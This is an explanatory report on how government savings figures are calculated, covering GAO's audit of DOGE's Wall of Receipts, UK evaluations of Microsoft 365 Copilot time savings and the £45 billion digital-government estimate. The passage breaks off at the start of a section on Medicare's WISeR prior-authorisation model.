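GAO's *DOGE Wall of Receipts* (2026), report GAO-26-108615, covers the page as it stood on 7 July 2026. DOGE claimed $215 billion in total savings, including $110.3 billion in the three categories that GAO audited.

| | Entries | DOGE's figure | What GAO found |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Contracts | 13,476 | $61.0 billion | DOGE's stated method accounts for $16.8 billion |
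| Grants | 15,887 | $49.2 billion | No way to verify the method for 96% of the savings |
| Leases | 264 | $113 million | $31.8 million in savings |

The largest clear error involves a Defense Health Agency contract for IT support at more than 700 military medical sites. DOGE marked it for cancellation, then met the officials who ran it and agreed to leave it alone. The agency didn't cancel the contract, shrink it or take back any money, but the Wall of Receipts continued to show a saving of $1,764,530,973.

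GAO also reviewed 21 contracts in detail at the Defense Department and the Department of Health and Human Services. DOGE's claimed savings from these contracts, summed from GAO's tables, came to about $7.5 billion. The agencies had taken back $77.8 million of committed money, or about 1% of that. GAO mostly picked contracts with very large claims, so the 1% is not a reliable estimate for the whole page. The agencies also lowered several ceilings by hundreds of millions of dollars or more. GAO classifies that as potential cost avoidance, because it saves nothing immediately and officials can reverse it.

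The Air Force cut the ceiling on a $12.5 billion IT modernisation contract by $3.75 billion, and DOGE claimed $4 billion in savings. An Air Force official told GAO that the ceiling could be raised again if spending approached it, and that approval would be likely because the need was critical. DOGE also claimed $28.4 million in savings from a financial management contract after the contracting agency removed the optional work. The agency then paid for a six-month extension and gave the same company a new $27.4 million contract for the same work, without competition. That leaves a saving of at most $1 million, before subtracting the cost of the extension.

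The page's total for leases was more than double the sum of its entries, which came to $53.5 million. GSA had already begun to end 108 of the 264 leases before DOGE existed, so $15.3 million of the savings would have happened anyway. DOGE also left out the costs of moving and of reversing terminations. When one agency asked to keep its building, the landlord refused to withdraw the termination, and GSA had to sign a new lease that costs over $1.5 million more a year.

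GAO's 96% figure for grants means that nobody outside DOGE can tell how DOGE arrived at those savings, not that the savings are zero. The stated formula needs each grant's total value, which the official spending database doesn't record. GAO tried three other formulas and could reproduce only 4% of the savings.

### The official response, and the case for the page

GAO recommended only that the White House, through DOGE, prominently display the data's known problems and limitations on the page. It did not ask for corrections, so complying would leave the $1.76 billion in place with a warning. DOGE did not answer GAO's questions or comment on the draft. The White House did not tell reporters whether it would comply, according to FedScoop's *DOGE ‘Wall of Receipts’ padded figures, included baseless claims*. GAO lists the recommendation as open. DOGE's temporary organisation closed on 4 July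 2026, and its staff had last updated the page in January, so it isn't clear who would make the change.

The best case for the page comes from GAO's own report, since there is no official defence to draw on. DOGE did warn readers that the page covered only some of the terminations and might not match government databases. Some of the cuts were real, and the page missed others. DOGE recorded no savings for 5,812 contracts, including one for COVID-19 testing from which the health department took back about $50 million. Congress then cancelled almost all of that money, which made it the most certain saving in GAO's sample.

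### A defensible baseline for cancelled contracts

For a contract, the baseline should be what the agency would probably have spent. Suppose a contract has a ceiling of $100 million over five years. The agency has spent $10 million a year for two years and then cancels it. DOGE's method gives a saving of $80 million. At the same pace, the agency would have spent only $30 million more. If it pays $2 million to settle with the contractor and $18 million for a smaller contract to cover the essential work, then:

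$30 million − $2 million − $18 million = $10 million

An agency with evidence that spending was about to rise could justify a higher baseline, and one that had planned to let the contract lapse should use a lower one. The $10 million becomes a cashable saving only if neither the agency nor Congress spends it on something else. Similarly, under the 2017 purchasing guidance, managers who cut a service to pay for an unplanned IT upgrade can't report the cut as a saving.

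Savings from ending a lease are simpler to calculate. GSA multiplies the daily rent by the days left on the lease, which is reasonable if the government would otherwise have kept the building and GSA subtracts termination fees and moving costs. For grants, the calculation starts with the amount awarded but not yet paid, minus the cost of closing the grant. A net figure also has to include the public's loss of whatever the grant would have paid for.

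Unlike OneGov's total, the Wall of Receipts lists claims one by one, which makes them easier to check. GAO could find the defence contract because it had its own line. Checking was much harder for the 3,751 entries where DOGE left out contract numbers. GSA has a clearer formula but publishes a single total, and only government users can download its detailed discount sheet. GSA could publish a line for each OneGov agreement with the list price, the last price agencies paid, the number of licences they held before the offer and the number of people who used the tool last month. Outsiders could then recalculate the $1.4 billion.

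## Three British evaluations of the same AI assistant

The size of a discount does not show how much staff gain from using a tool. The British government gave 20,000 civil servants in 12 government organisations licences for Microsoft 365 Copilot in a trial from 30 September to 31 December 2024. Copilot is an assistant that works inside Word, Outlook, Teams, Excel and PowerPoint, and it runs on large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT. Staff can ask it to draft and summarise text, take notes in meetings and search their own files.

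The Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025) covers the whole trial and contains the well-known claim that the tool could save each user nearly two weeks a year. Two of the 12 organisations taking part also studied their own staff, in the Department for Work and Pensions' *An Evaluation of DWP's Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026) and the Department for Business and Trade's *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025). All three evaluated the same product at about the same time, so their disagreement comes in large part from what the evaluators asked and how they counted the answers.

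| | Government Digital Service | Work and Pensions | Business and Trade |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Licences | 20,000 | 3,549 | 1,000 |
| Who answered | 7,115 users | 1,716 users (48%) and 2,535 non-users (27%) | 300 users (32%) |
| What they reported | Minutes saved per day | Time spent per day on eight tasks | Hours per task, with and without Copilot |
| Comparison group | None | Staff without licences | None for the diaries |
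| Main result | 26 minutes a day | 19 minutes a day | Savings that vary by task, and no evidence of higher productivity |

### 26 minutes a day

Towards the end of the trial, the Government Digital Service asked users how much time Copilot saved them on an average day. The answers ranged from "none or less than 5 minutes" to "more than an hour". Analysts replaced each answer with the middle of its range, counted the top answer as 60 minutes, and got an average of 26 minutes. About 17% of users had noticed no clear saving, and more than a third reported saving over half an hour.

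That scale had no answer for users who lost time. A user who spent 15 minutes a day repairing bad drafts would have had to choose the lowest answer, so the survey counted the wasted time as roughly zero. Parker criticised other studies for the same flaw.

The 7,115 people who replied held about 36% of the licences and were probably keener on Copilot than the rest. Only 2% of them had never used it, whereas Microsoft's usage data suggest that about 20% of licence holders went a whole month without using it. If the other 12,885 licence holders had saved no time, the average saving across all 20,000 would be about 9 minutes. They must have saved some, so the average probably lies between 9 and 26 minutes, even if everyone who replied estimated correctly.

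A ministerial statement published by UK Parliament (2025) said the experiment used "a robust methodology". Microsoft described it more accurately as a "user perception study", but credited the savings to all 20,000 workers. The Government Digital Service was more careful than either and told readers to weigh self-reported savings alongside research on how reliable such figures are.

### 19 minutes, or two and a half hours

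Unlike the wider trial, the Work and Pensions evaluation included a comparison group without Copilot. In February 2025 the department surveyed its licence holders, and in March it surveyed a random sample of staff without licences, matched to the licence holders by grade and business area. Only central office staff had received Copilot, so the results may not apply to Jobcentres, where the department serves the public.

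The evaluators worked out how long people spent each day on eight routine tasks, such as writing emails and searching for information. They then used regression, a statistical method that compares users with non-users who are similar in other recorded ways. They ran nine versions and held more characteristics constant each time. Four of them show the pattern:

| Characteristics held constant | Estimated saving, minutes a day | 95% confidence interval |
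| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 10 | 7 to 12 |
| Business area, grade, gender, age, job type and health | 11 | 9 to 14 |
| All of those, plus interest in AI | 19 | 17 to 22 |
| All of those, plus experience with AI tools | 19 | 17 to 22 |

The estimate nearly doubled once the evaluators accounted for interest in AI. One would usually expect it to fall, since enthusiasts tend to make a tool look better than it is. The Department for Work and Pensions explains that people who are keen on AI may spend longer on these tasks anyway.

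To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose keen staff spend 60 minutes a day on email without Copilot, other staff spend 40, and Copilot saves each user 20. Suppose also that three-quarters of users are keen, compared with a quarter of non-users.

Non-users: (¼ × 60) + (¾ × 40) = 45 minutes

Users: (¾ × 40) + (¼ × 20) = 35 minutes

The simple comparison gives a saving of 10 minutes. Comparing keen users with keen non-users, and other users with other non-users, gives the correct saving of 20 minutes.

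The correction works only if the evaluators measured keenness properly, but they asked users to recall how interested they had been when they first heard about Copilot. By then users had had months to form an opinion of it, and those who came to like it may remember having wanted it all along. Work and Pensions acknowledges the problem. The intervals for 10 and 19 minutes don't overlap, so the choice of what to hold constant matters far more here than the statistical margin of error. The department chose the ninth version before it collected any data, so it can't have picked that version for its higher result.

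A bigger problem is that the 19 minutes is an average across eight tasks, not a daily total. The estimated savings were 26 minutes for searching for information, 25 for writing emails, 24 for summarising information, 20 for producing written materials, 19 for scheduling meetings, 17 for checking one's own writing, 15 for data analysis or coding, and 9 for summarising meetings. Those add up to 155 minutes, so if the estimates are taken literally, Copilot saved each user more than two and a half hours a day.

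Users reported saving much less time. When the department asked them directly, 30% said they saved more than an hour a day, 33% said 30 to 60 minutes, 27% said less than half an hour, and the rest reported no saving. The Government Digital Service's method of taking midpoints puts the average at about 37 minutes a day. Work and Pensions treats its regression as the more conservative check on what users said, but the regression's total is about four times as large.

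That total is hard to believe. Some of the eight categories overlap, so a person who polished an email might have counted the same minutes under both "writing an email" and "checking own writing". Users and non-users may also have differed in ways that the survey didn't record. Comparing the 19 minutes with the 26 would be misleading, because they aren't both savings over a whole day.

### Counting wasted time as a loss

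Business and Trade asked all its licence holders to keep a diary for one week in November 2024 and record every task they did with Copilot. (People who were away could use the week before or after.) It received 300 usable diaries, which listed 1,424 tasks. The analysts then calculated savings in five steps:

1. For each task, the user entered the hours it took with Copilot and the hours it would have taken without. The initial saving is the second number minus the first.
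2. The analysts checked extreme entries and removed obvious mistakes, such as minutes entered as hours. That left 1,411 tasks.
3. If the user did not use Copilot's output, the analysts threw away the initial saving and entered the time spent as a negative number.
4. They did the same if the user would not have done the task that week without a Copilot licence. The department calls these "novel" tasks.
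5. They averaged the results for each type of task.

Suppose an official uses Copilot for an hour on a piece of analysis that she thinks would have taken three hours by hand. The initial saving is two hours. If she discards the result, the entry becomes minus one hour, because she spent an hour and got nothing. If she only did the analysis because she had Copilot, the entry also becomes minus one, since without the tool she would have spent no time on it at all. If four out of ten such tasks are unused or novel, then:

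(6 × 2 hours − 4 × 1 hour) ÷ 10 = 0.8 hours

The average saving falls from 2 hours to 0.8, although nobody changed a single estimate. These are some of the department's actual results:

| Task | Diary entries | Hours saved, as reported | After adjusting for unused output | After adjusting for unused output and novel tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Drafting documents | 114 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
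| Summarising meetings | 233 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 0.7 |
| Data analysis | 47 | 2.0 | 1.7 | 0.6 |
| Editing documents | 92 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| Writing emails | 165 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Presentations | 78 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| Generating images | 22 | 1.5 | 0.3 | −0.5 |
| Scheduling | 14 | 0.0 | −0.5 | −0.6 |

The adjustment hardly changed the time saved on drafting, because people mostly used Copilot to draft documents that they had to write anyway, and they mostly used the text. Data analysis had looked like one of the tool's best uses, but the adjustment cut its time saving by 70%. Image generation went from saving an hour and a half to losing half an hour.

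The Department for Business and Trade publishes no overall average, but multiplying each task's saving by its number of entries gives an estimate. The diaries report roughly 1,390 hours saved in the week, or about 55 minutes per diarist per working day. After the analysts adjust for time spent on discarded or unnecessary work, the saving falls to about 600 hours, or 24 minutes per diarist per working day.

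The adjustment for unused output is the easier of the two to defend, because time spent on slides that nobody shows is lost, although a discarded draft may occasionally have helped someone think. The adjustment could also overstate the loss. If a user rejected Copilot's version, redid the task by hand and entered the total time, the analysts would have counted the redoing as a loss too.

The treatment of novel tasks is more debatable. The analysts entered them as pure losses, which assumes the results were worth nothing. But an official who analyses a dataset that had sat untouched for a year may have done something useful, and a fair account would credit the tool with that extra work. For data analysis, the estimates of 1.7 hours and 0.6 hours differ only in how they value novel tasks. I would treat the last column as the pessimistic estimate and the one before it as the optimistic one,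 and both are better than the first.

The adjustment also leaves out checking time and unnoticed errors. The diary asked only whether checking took more or less time than usual, so the analysts could not subtract checking time in hours. Users said that checking took longer than usual for 30% of slide decks and less time for 51% of emails. About 22% of diarists had noticed Copilot presenting false information as fact, 43% had not, and the rest were unsure, had not used it or did not answer. If a user missed an error, the diary would still count the time saved on that task.

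### Eleven people under observation

The Department for Business and Trade knew that diaries could be biased, so two researchers also watched over a shared screen as staff did set tasks. Three people with Copilot and three without analysed a fictional dataset in Excel and presented the results on a PowerPoint slide. Another three with Copilot and two without summarised a pair of reports and wrote a short email about them. A researcher who did not know who had used Copilot marked the work from 1 to 5.

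| Task | Time with Copilot | Time without | Accuracy with Copilot | Accuracy without |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Data analysis in Excel | 25:01 | 20:33 | 1.5 | 2.7 |
| PowerPoint slide | 10:47 | 18:30 | 1.5 | 5.0 |
| Summarising reports | 12:37 | 41:34 | 4.0 | 2.5 |
| Writing an email | 7:30 | 7:43 | 4.3 | 4.0 |

People with Copilot were slower and less accurate in Excel. They summarised the reports better and in less than a third of the time. They also made the slide almost eight minutes faster, but it was much worse. Under the Treasury's rule that an efficiency must maintain the service, the faster work would not count as a saving.

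With 11 people, one slow reader or one Excel expert could produce any of these gaps. The summary time without Copilot is an average of two people. The department advises caution about the results, but it also concludes that they follow similar trends to the diaries and that bias therefore had little effect on the time savings. That conclusion is too generous, because the observed sessions agree with the diaries on summaries and emails but contradict them on Excel, where diarists reported a saving, and on PowerPoint, where diarists reported none.

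Even so, the sessions are the only part of the three evaluations in which someone other than the user timed the work and judged its quality. The design is worth repeating with a few hundred people.

### Volunteers and silent colleagues

Selection bias affects all three evaluations, in different places. At Work and Pensions, it arose from how managers handed out licences, which was first-come, first-served and often to people whom colleagues had nominated. The largest difference the evaluators found between users and non-users was in their interest in Copilot, and it was much larger than any difference in grade or job.

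Business and Trade did better at the start, giving about 70% of its licences to volunteers and the other 30% to a random sample of staff. But only 18% of the diaries came from the random group. That is about 54 diaries from 300 people, compared with 246 from 700 volunteers, so volunteers were about twice as likely to reply. The department decided not to correct for this because the two groups were equally satisfied with Copilot. But its published list of tests does not include a comparison of the time each group saved, and a sample of 54 could easily be too small to show a real difference.

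Business and Trade also came close to running a randomised trial, because it had already picked 300 people at random. If it had picked another 300 the same way, given them no licence and asked both groups how long their work took, it could have estimated how long the work would have taken without the assistant, and would not have had to adjust for enthusiasm.

Its tests did show that respondents resembled the department in age, sex and grade. But personnel records don't show how keen people are, and bored staff are less likely to fill in a three-sheet spreadsheet about an AI assistant.

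According to Collab365's *HMRC trial gives Copilot adoption a cautious productivity baseline*, HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the tax authority, later avoided relying on volunteers by allocating 3,000 licences at random across its roles. It adjusted the savings that people reported for uneven use and for bias in who answered, and found a saving of 2–3% of the working week, or about an hour. Office Watch's *Copilot Saves “43 Minutes a Day”?* converts that to roughly 12 minutes a day, less than half of the Government Digital Service's figure. Participants still estimated their own savings, so 12 minutes may also be too high, but it falls within the range of 9 to 26 minutes that the earlier survey allows. The size of the saving matters to HMRC because it bought 32,000 licences and planned to have 50,000 in 2026, as Computer Weekly's *HMRC rolls out Microsoft Copilot AI* reported.

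### How well people judge their own minutes

Users of the same product reported very different time savings depending on how evaluators asked. The Government Digital Service's survey gave 26 minutes a day, the direct question at Work and Pensions gave about 37, and the Business and Trade diaries gave about 55 before adjustment. The groups were not identical, but their differences probably don't explain a twofold gap in reported savings.

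A diary should be less affected by forgetting than a survey at the end of three months, because people record each task in the week they do it. But it doesn't help them with the harder estimate of how long the task would have taken without Copilot. Someone who has just got a summary in ten seconds may well assume she saved an afternoon of reading, when she would actually have skimmed the executive summary.

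Some people also had a reason to guess high, because they were surveyed while hoping to keep the tool. At Work and Pensions, 77% of users said they were extremely interested in having their licence extended, and the department admits that a wish to keep access may have influenced the answers.

Usage records offer a check that doesn't depend on memory. At Business and Trade, Microsoft's dashboard counted an average of 72 Copilot actions per licence holder over 63 working days, or 1.14 a day. For the average licence holder there to save 26 minutes a day, each action would have to save about 23 minutes. That's plausible for the notes of a long meeting but much less so for an email, where diarists reported saving about 12 minutes.

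### Where the saved time went

Even a perfectly measured saving of 26 minutes is only a gross saving. The Government Digital Service says it could not identify how people spent the saved time, although most users agreed that they now did more strategic work. At Work and Pensions, 89% of the users who answered a question about the saved time said they had spent it on other work tasks, and around 60% said they had used it to improve the quality of their work or to plan ahead. People interviewed at Business and Trade mentioned strategic work, training sessions and a lunchtime walk.

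The novel tasks in the diaries suggest that some of the saved time also goes back into using Copilot. An official might save an hour on meeting notes and spend half of it generating pictures for a presentation. A survey that measures only time saved would record the full hour without showing that half of it went to the pictures.

None of the three evaluations counted what staff produced, such as briefings written, cases closed or questions answered, with or without the tool. Work and Pensions asked people to rate the quality of their own work on a seven-point scale, and users scored themselves about half a point higher than similar non-users. These ratings are some evidence of quality, but people who enjoy a tool may feel better about their work even if its readers notice no change.

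The Department for Business and Trade reported that it had found no robust evidence that the time savings were raising productivity. Civil Service World headlined its *Copilot* article "DBT trial finds time savings but no productivity improvement", which is a much stronger claim. The department said that productivity was not a key aim of the evaluation, so it had collected limited data on it. Apart from what users said, its evidence came mainly from a focus group of five colleagues without licences, plus a sixth who replied by email. They had not noticed any improvement, but few people would notice if a colleague saved 24 minutes a day. The evaluation would probably have reported much the same result whether productivity had risen, fallen or stayed the same.

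Measuring output would have been hard in some of these offices. A benefits team can count decisions, but a policy team may spend three months on one paper, and counting papers would favour short, bad ones. Evaluators could still have sampled work from officials with and without Copilot and had other officials mark it without knowing who used it, as Business and Trade did on a tiny scale.

The evaluations also leave out most of the costs needed to calculate a net saving, including the price of a licence, the hours people spent learning to use Copilot, and the cost of errors that reached someone else. Thomas and Woolgar wrote in *Discover DBT's M365 Copilot evaluation report* (September 2025) that the Department for Business and Trade was still evaluating value for money.

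### A product that kept changing

Microsoft added features to Copilot while the Government Digital Service was still testing it. Departments were very interested in one of them, tailored assistants called agents, but it arrived too late for the evaluation. The Department for Work and Pensions warns that later versions may perform differently from the one it studied. By late 2026 they almost certainly do, because language models have improved greatly in two years. The poor results in Excel and PowerPoint are probably the most out of date, and they are a poor basis for deciding what to buy now.

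The figures for minutes saved are therefore mostly of historical interest, but the methods still work. Business and Trade's adjustment only requires asking two more questions about each task: whether the person used the output, and whether they would have done the task anyway. A department could add both to its next survey of any AI tool and report the novel tasks separately, so that readers can decide what the extra work was worth.

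## How minutes saved became billions of pounds

Analysts turn minutes saved per person into a national saving by multiplying them by a number of people, a number of working days and a wage. The best-known British figure of this kind is £45 billion a year, which ministers give as the potential gain from making public services fully digital. It comes from the *State of digital government review* (2025), which the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology published before the Copilot trial reported any results. The figure includes gains from ordinary online forms as well as AI, but most of it depends on automating office work. Microsoft cites it when publicising the Copilot trial.

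### Where the £45 billion comes from

DSIT described the £45 billion in a couple of sentences, as 4–7% of public spending, and said that the vast majority would come from reducing manual work. The components came out a few months later, when the department had to answer a question in the House of Lords. Its answer, which appears in Parallel Parliament's *Electronic Government* (2025), lists £36 billion from automating routine tasks, £4 billion from moving services online and £6 billion from reducing fraud. (They add up to £46 billion, presumably because of rounding.)

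According to the answer, analysts had scaled up a study of the civil service to the wider public sector, "with overlaying case studies". It did not name the case studies, so readers can't connect any of the three components to a system that had been installed and measured.

Journalists and MPs later got more detail about the £36 billion. DSIT appears to have worked in three steps:

1. Analysts estimated how much of each civil service grade's time goes on routine tasks. Government Transformation's *Government estimates AI could do 62% of administrative assistant's work* gives 62% for administrative assistants, the most junior grade, and 48% for executive officers. The news outlet Politico had obtained the figures through freedom of information requests.
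2. They assumed that technology could take over 100% of those tasks. Dame Chi Onwurah, who chairs Parliament's science committee, said so at a hearing recorded in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Digital centre of Government* (2025).
3. They applied the result to the whole public sector.

By this method, an administrative assistant earning £25,000 would represent a potential saving of £15,500 a year. The technology site Verdict quotes a DSIT note saying that the analysis "does not assess the current feasibility of automating them using existing AI capabilities". AI has improved a great deal since early 2025, so that objection is weaker now. But an assumption of 100% leaves no room for rework or for cases the system can't handle.

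The third step assumes that nurses, teachers and police officers have about as much routine work that could be removed as the people analysts studied. The government has given two accounts of who those people were. The Lords answer mentions only the civil service. Computer Weekly's *Will the government be able to achieve its £45bn savings target* reports a note from Feryal Clark, then the minister for AI and digital government, which says the original analysis also covered the NHS and the police. That wider coverage would better support the assumption, though it would still be an extrapolation.

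Clark's note also puts the productivity gains at £36 billion to £72 billion and calls the lower figure conservative. This range probably explains the "4–7%". If £46 billion is 4% of public spending, total spending is £1,150 billion, and the upper estimate of £82 billion is about 7% of it. DSIT therefore seems to have treated automating every routine task as the cautious case.

The review's examples of real deployments show much smaller savings. Police officers can now look up a driver's licence photo on a handheld device at the roadside, which DSIT credits with saving over 500,000 police hours. This is an ordinary database lookup, not machine learning. At £30 an hour, those hours are worth £15 million. Even if the police save that much every year, it would take 2,400 services of the same size to reach £36 billion.

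### What the estimate is good for

In May 2025 the government declined to split the £45 billion by department or to say how much of it was cash-releasing. According to Parallel Parliament, it said the estimate was meant "to highlight the value at stake" and that any actual project would need its own appraisal. That is a legitimate use, because a government deciding how much attention to give digital reform needs to know whether the potential is nearer £400 million or £40 billion, and a rough model is precise enough for that.

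Laura Gilbert, the government's former head of AI, told MPs that the methodology was "perfectly good" but also "a guess", Computer Weekly reported. She expected some large, easy gains at first, then many projects that might each need a year and a half of investment to save 1%. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, less cautiously called the savings "a £45bn jackpot". Clark's note gave no date for achieving them, and the government had not yet worked out the investment required.

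It is also unclear how much of the £45 billion could ever be cashable. The government expected "a sizable proportion" to be. Nick Davies of the Institute for Government, a think tank, told Onwurah's committee that most public spending goes on salaries and infrastructure, so cash savings on that scale would require large cuts to staff or investment. He thought improving services by the same value within existing budgets was more achievable.

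A newer estimate in the Government Digital Service's *Digital and Data Benefits framework* suggests that the cashable part is small. The estimate covers only the civil service. Analysts used a large language model to read 200,000 job descriptions and found potential savings of £6.3 billion a year, of which £1.1 billion would reduce costs. If the same proportion of the £45 billion were cashable, about £8 billion would be.

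The other £5.2 billion consists of productivity gains, which the framework equates to 5.2 million working hours. That is £1,000 an hour, so the printed figures must contain an error, which should have been caught before publication. If the hours are per week, the rate falls to about £23, which is plausible.

### A language model as the judge

The Tony Blair Institute, the former prime minister's think tank, had already used a language model in this way in 2024. Dunton (2024), in *Blair pushes potential for AI to reduce public sector workforce costs*, reported its headline results: AI could save £10 billion a year by the end of the new parliament and £34 billion a year by the end of the next one. The method had four steps:

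1. The researchers took descriptions of work from O*NET, a database covering nearly 1,000 occupations in the United States.
2. They had a version of ChatGPT judge which tasks AI could do.
3. They applied those judgements to the British public sector. In the Tony Blair Institute's *The Potential Impact of AI on the Public Sector Workforce*, AI could partly automate more than 40% of tasks and save a fifth of workers' time. This includes hardware such as sensors and advanced robots as well as software.
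4. They converted the time into money, estimated how quickly the public sector could adopt AI, and subtracted the costs of doing so.

The second step drew most of the criticism. PC Gamer's *AI predicts that AI job automation is beneficial* cites experts interviewed by the technology site 404 Media who objected that AI is not a reliable source on how useful AI is. One compared the step to shaking a Magic 8 Ball, a toy that gives random answers.

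The method is better than that, because a panel of human experts would also have been guessing about thousands of tasks and would have taken far longer. Language models have improved so much since 2024 that a judgement made then about what AI can do is more likely to be too low than too high. The institute also subtracted costs, which DSIT did not, and said the fiscal savings depended on the government choosing to "bank" the time by employing fewer people.

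That condition matters more than the choice of judge. Dunton reports that the institute expected the loss of around 1.15 million jobs. This is close to a fifth of the roughly six million people in the British public sector, the same as the proportion of time saved. The model therefore seems to convert nearly all the saved time into job cuts. In practice, scattered minutes seldom add up to posts that a manager can cut, least of all on a hospital ward that always needs a nurse.

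The baseline is an assumption as well. The institute inferred how British public servants spend their time from descriptions of American jobs, then inferred how long the same work would take with AI, without observing either. GSA's OneGov totals at least started from orders that agencies had placed.

The AI Security Institute, the British government body that studies advanced AI, has piloted a direct test. It also starts from O*NET tasks, but a representative sample of UK workers carries them out under controlled conditions. This is slower than asking a model, but it can show that a tool wastes time on some tasks.

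Readers should also check what a study claims AI can do to a task. Microsoft cites research from the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national centre for AI research, that AI could "support" up to 41% of public sector tasks. It adds that teachers spend nearly 100 minutes a day planning lessons, and that AI could support up to 75% of that. The time saved would be less than 75 minutes, because a teacher who quickly gets a draft worksheet still has to read it, correct it and fit it to the class.

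### Scaling up what users report

Trials of real tools at least begin with people who used something. Between November 2024 and February 2025, more than 1,000 technical staff in about 50 British public bodies tried AI coding assistants, which suggest and write software code. They estimated that they saved 56 minutes a day on average, and the government announced this as 28 working days a year. The scaling factor is the number of working days in a year:

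56 minutes × 220 days = 205 hours; 205 ÷ 7.4 hours a day = 28 days

The multiplication is correct but adds no evidence. The trial lasted four months, so the yearly figure assumes the benefit stays the same for the other eight. Participants used only about 15% of the AI's code without editing it, so the result also depends on whether they remembered to subtract the editing time. The 28 days saved can't be applied to other officials. According to DSIT, digital and data staff make up around 6% of central government, and many of them don't write code.

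The NHS claim is larger and harder to follow. In October 2025 the government announced that Copilot could save NHS staff 400,000 hours a month, after a trial with more than 30,000 staff in 90 NHS organisations. Users reported saving 43 minutes a day, which the announcement converted to five weeks a year. That conversion is right only if staff work 260 days a year, every weekday with no holidays. If they work 220 days, the saving is just over four weeks.

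The 400,000 hours come largely from a different calculation, based on the number of NHS meetings and emails. The government expected AI notes to save 83,333 hours across a million online meetings a month, which is exactly five minutes per meeting. It expected summaries of email chains to save another 271,000 hours. Since NHS staff send about 10.3 million emails a month, that is around 95 seconds for every email, however short.

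The two calculations don't agree with each other:

43 minutes × 20 days × 30,000 people = 430,000 hours a month

If users really saved the 43 minutes they reported, the trial group alone would save more time than the government expected from the whole NHS, which employs about 1.5 million people. Either the national total is far too low or the users overestimated their savings. HMRC allocated licences at random and found a saving of about 12 minutes, which makes an overestimate by users more likely.

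### How the errors multiply

Suppose a government gives an AI assistant to 500,000 officials, roughly the size of the British civil service, and a survey finds that users save 30 minutes a day. The left-hand column gives the sum that would go in the press release. In the right-hand column, the real saving is 15 minutes a day, half the officials use the tool, and half the saved time turns into extra output or lower spending.

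| | Press release | Three factors halved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Minutes saved per user per day | 30 | 15 |
| Users | 500,000 | 250,000 |
| Working days a year | 220 | 220 |
| Hours saved a year | 55 million | 13.75 million |
| Value of an hour | £30 | £30 |
| Value of the time | £1.65 billion | £412.5 million |
| Share turned into output or lower spending | 100% | 50% |
| Realised benefit | £1.65 billion | £206 million |

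The three corrections each halve the benefit, so together they cut it to an eighth. None of them is extreme. In the Government Digital Service's Copilot trial, about a fifth of licence holders went a whole month without using the tool, and many others will have used it only occasionally.

Costs don't shrink in the same way. If the government bought licences for all 500,000 officials at £300 each, it would pay £150 million in both cases. The net benefit would drop from £1.5 billion to £56 million, less than 4% of the first figure, before subtracting the cost of checking and errors.

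When an estimate multiplies several uncertain numbers, the errors can cancel out if some of the numbers are too high and others too low. The press release assumes that everyone uses the tool and that no saved time is wasted, so any error in those two factors makes the estimate too high. The number of minutes saved could be too low, but that is unlikely because it comes from surveys of people who hoped to keep their licences.

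An analyst can reduce the problem by publishing each factor separately with a range. Anyone who disagrees about the share of saved time that turns into output can then change that number, which is impossible when only a total like £45 billion is published.

### What anyone has saved so far

The government has published no total for how much of the £45 billion it has achieved. It left the £45 billion figure out of the 2025 Spending Review, which set departments' budgets. When an MP asked why, the Treasury described the figure as a long-term estimate of potential benefits, according to Parallel Parliament's *Public Sector* (2025). Parallel Parliament also records the Treasury saying in July 2025 that it had made no central assessment of what AI costs and saves in each public service.

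Departments have committed to much smaller savings. They plan to save almost £14 billion a year in 2028–29, including £9 billion from the NHS, according to the Institute for Fiscal Studies, an economic research institute. That is less than a third of £45 billion, and it covers every kind of efficiency. Davies put the total in the departments' efficiency plans lower, at £8–9 billion. About three-quarters of the plans mention AI, but he found them too vague to show what any one initiative would save.

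Departments may not be able to measure the largest component even if they achieve it, because their cost records are so thin. The National Audit Office's *Improving government's productivity through better cost information* (2025) found that some departments don't know where manual workarounds for old systems and poor data waste money. Much of the £36 billion is supposed to come from removing that manual work.

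Clifton-Brown's letter of March 2026, published as the House of Commons' *AI efficiencies* (2026), asked the Cabinet Office how it had calculated the "curiously specific" 26 minutes from the Copilot trial, and whether the benefits would outweigh the cost of licences, training, maintenance and cyber security. In June 2026 the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Rewiring the state* (2026) listed the £45 billion under "hype", one of its four barriers to digital reform. The committee argued that such projections confuse and demoralise civil servants and teach them that the government rewards over-optimism.

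The committee also wanted to know how much the government spends on digital projects each year. According to UK Parliament's *Government unable to say how much it spends on digital transformation* (2026), the government replied in October 2026 that its financial systems did not allow it to publish that figure, and that it would consider how to improve this "over time". Without the figure, nobody can calculate the programme's overall net saving, however well departments measure the benefits.

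Some of the available savings may not involve AI. Davies told the committee that the biggest efficiencies often come from simple things, such as working wi-fi or a laptop that doesn't take 30 minutes to turn on in the morning. Thirty minutes is more than the average Copilot user reported saving each day.

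## Counting refused payments as savings

Freed minutes seldom become money, but when a government refuses a payment, the money stays in its account. That makes averted spending, meaning payments that a system refused or stopped, an attractive figure to publish as a saving. The basic sum is:

Averted spending = number of refusals × average payment

Counting refused payments as savings gives the same result whether or not the claimants were entitled to the money. If an office refuses £500 to someone who was not entitled to it, taxpayers keep money they would have lost. Refusing £500 to someone who was entitled improves the office's accounts by the same amount, but the claimant bears the loss. A screening system that starts refusing more people by mistake will therefore appear to save more, as long as few of them appeal.

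### The WISeR model

The US government now pays companies a share of averted spending in a trial within Medicare, its health insurance programme mainly for people aged 65 and over. In traditional Medicare, doctors mostly treat patients first and then bill the government for each service, so they earn more by doing more. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, started the six-year trial in six states on 1 January 2026. Called the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction Model, or WISeR, it covers 13 services, including steroid injections into the spine, implanted nerve stimulators and skin substitutes for slow-healing wounds. Doctors who want to be sure of payment for these services now have to ask for approval first, a process known as prior authorisation. The Congressional Research Service's *Overview of the Medicare Wasteful and Inappropriate Service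 Reduction (WISeR) Model* (2025) ranks the trial among the largest expansions of prior authorisation in traditional Medicare's history.

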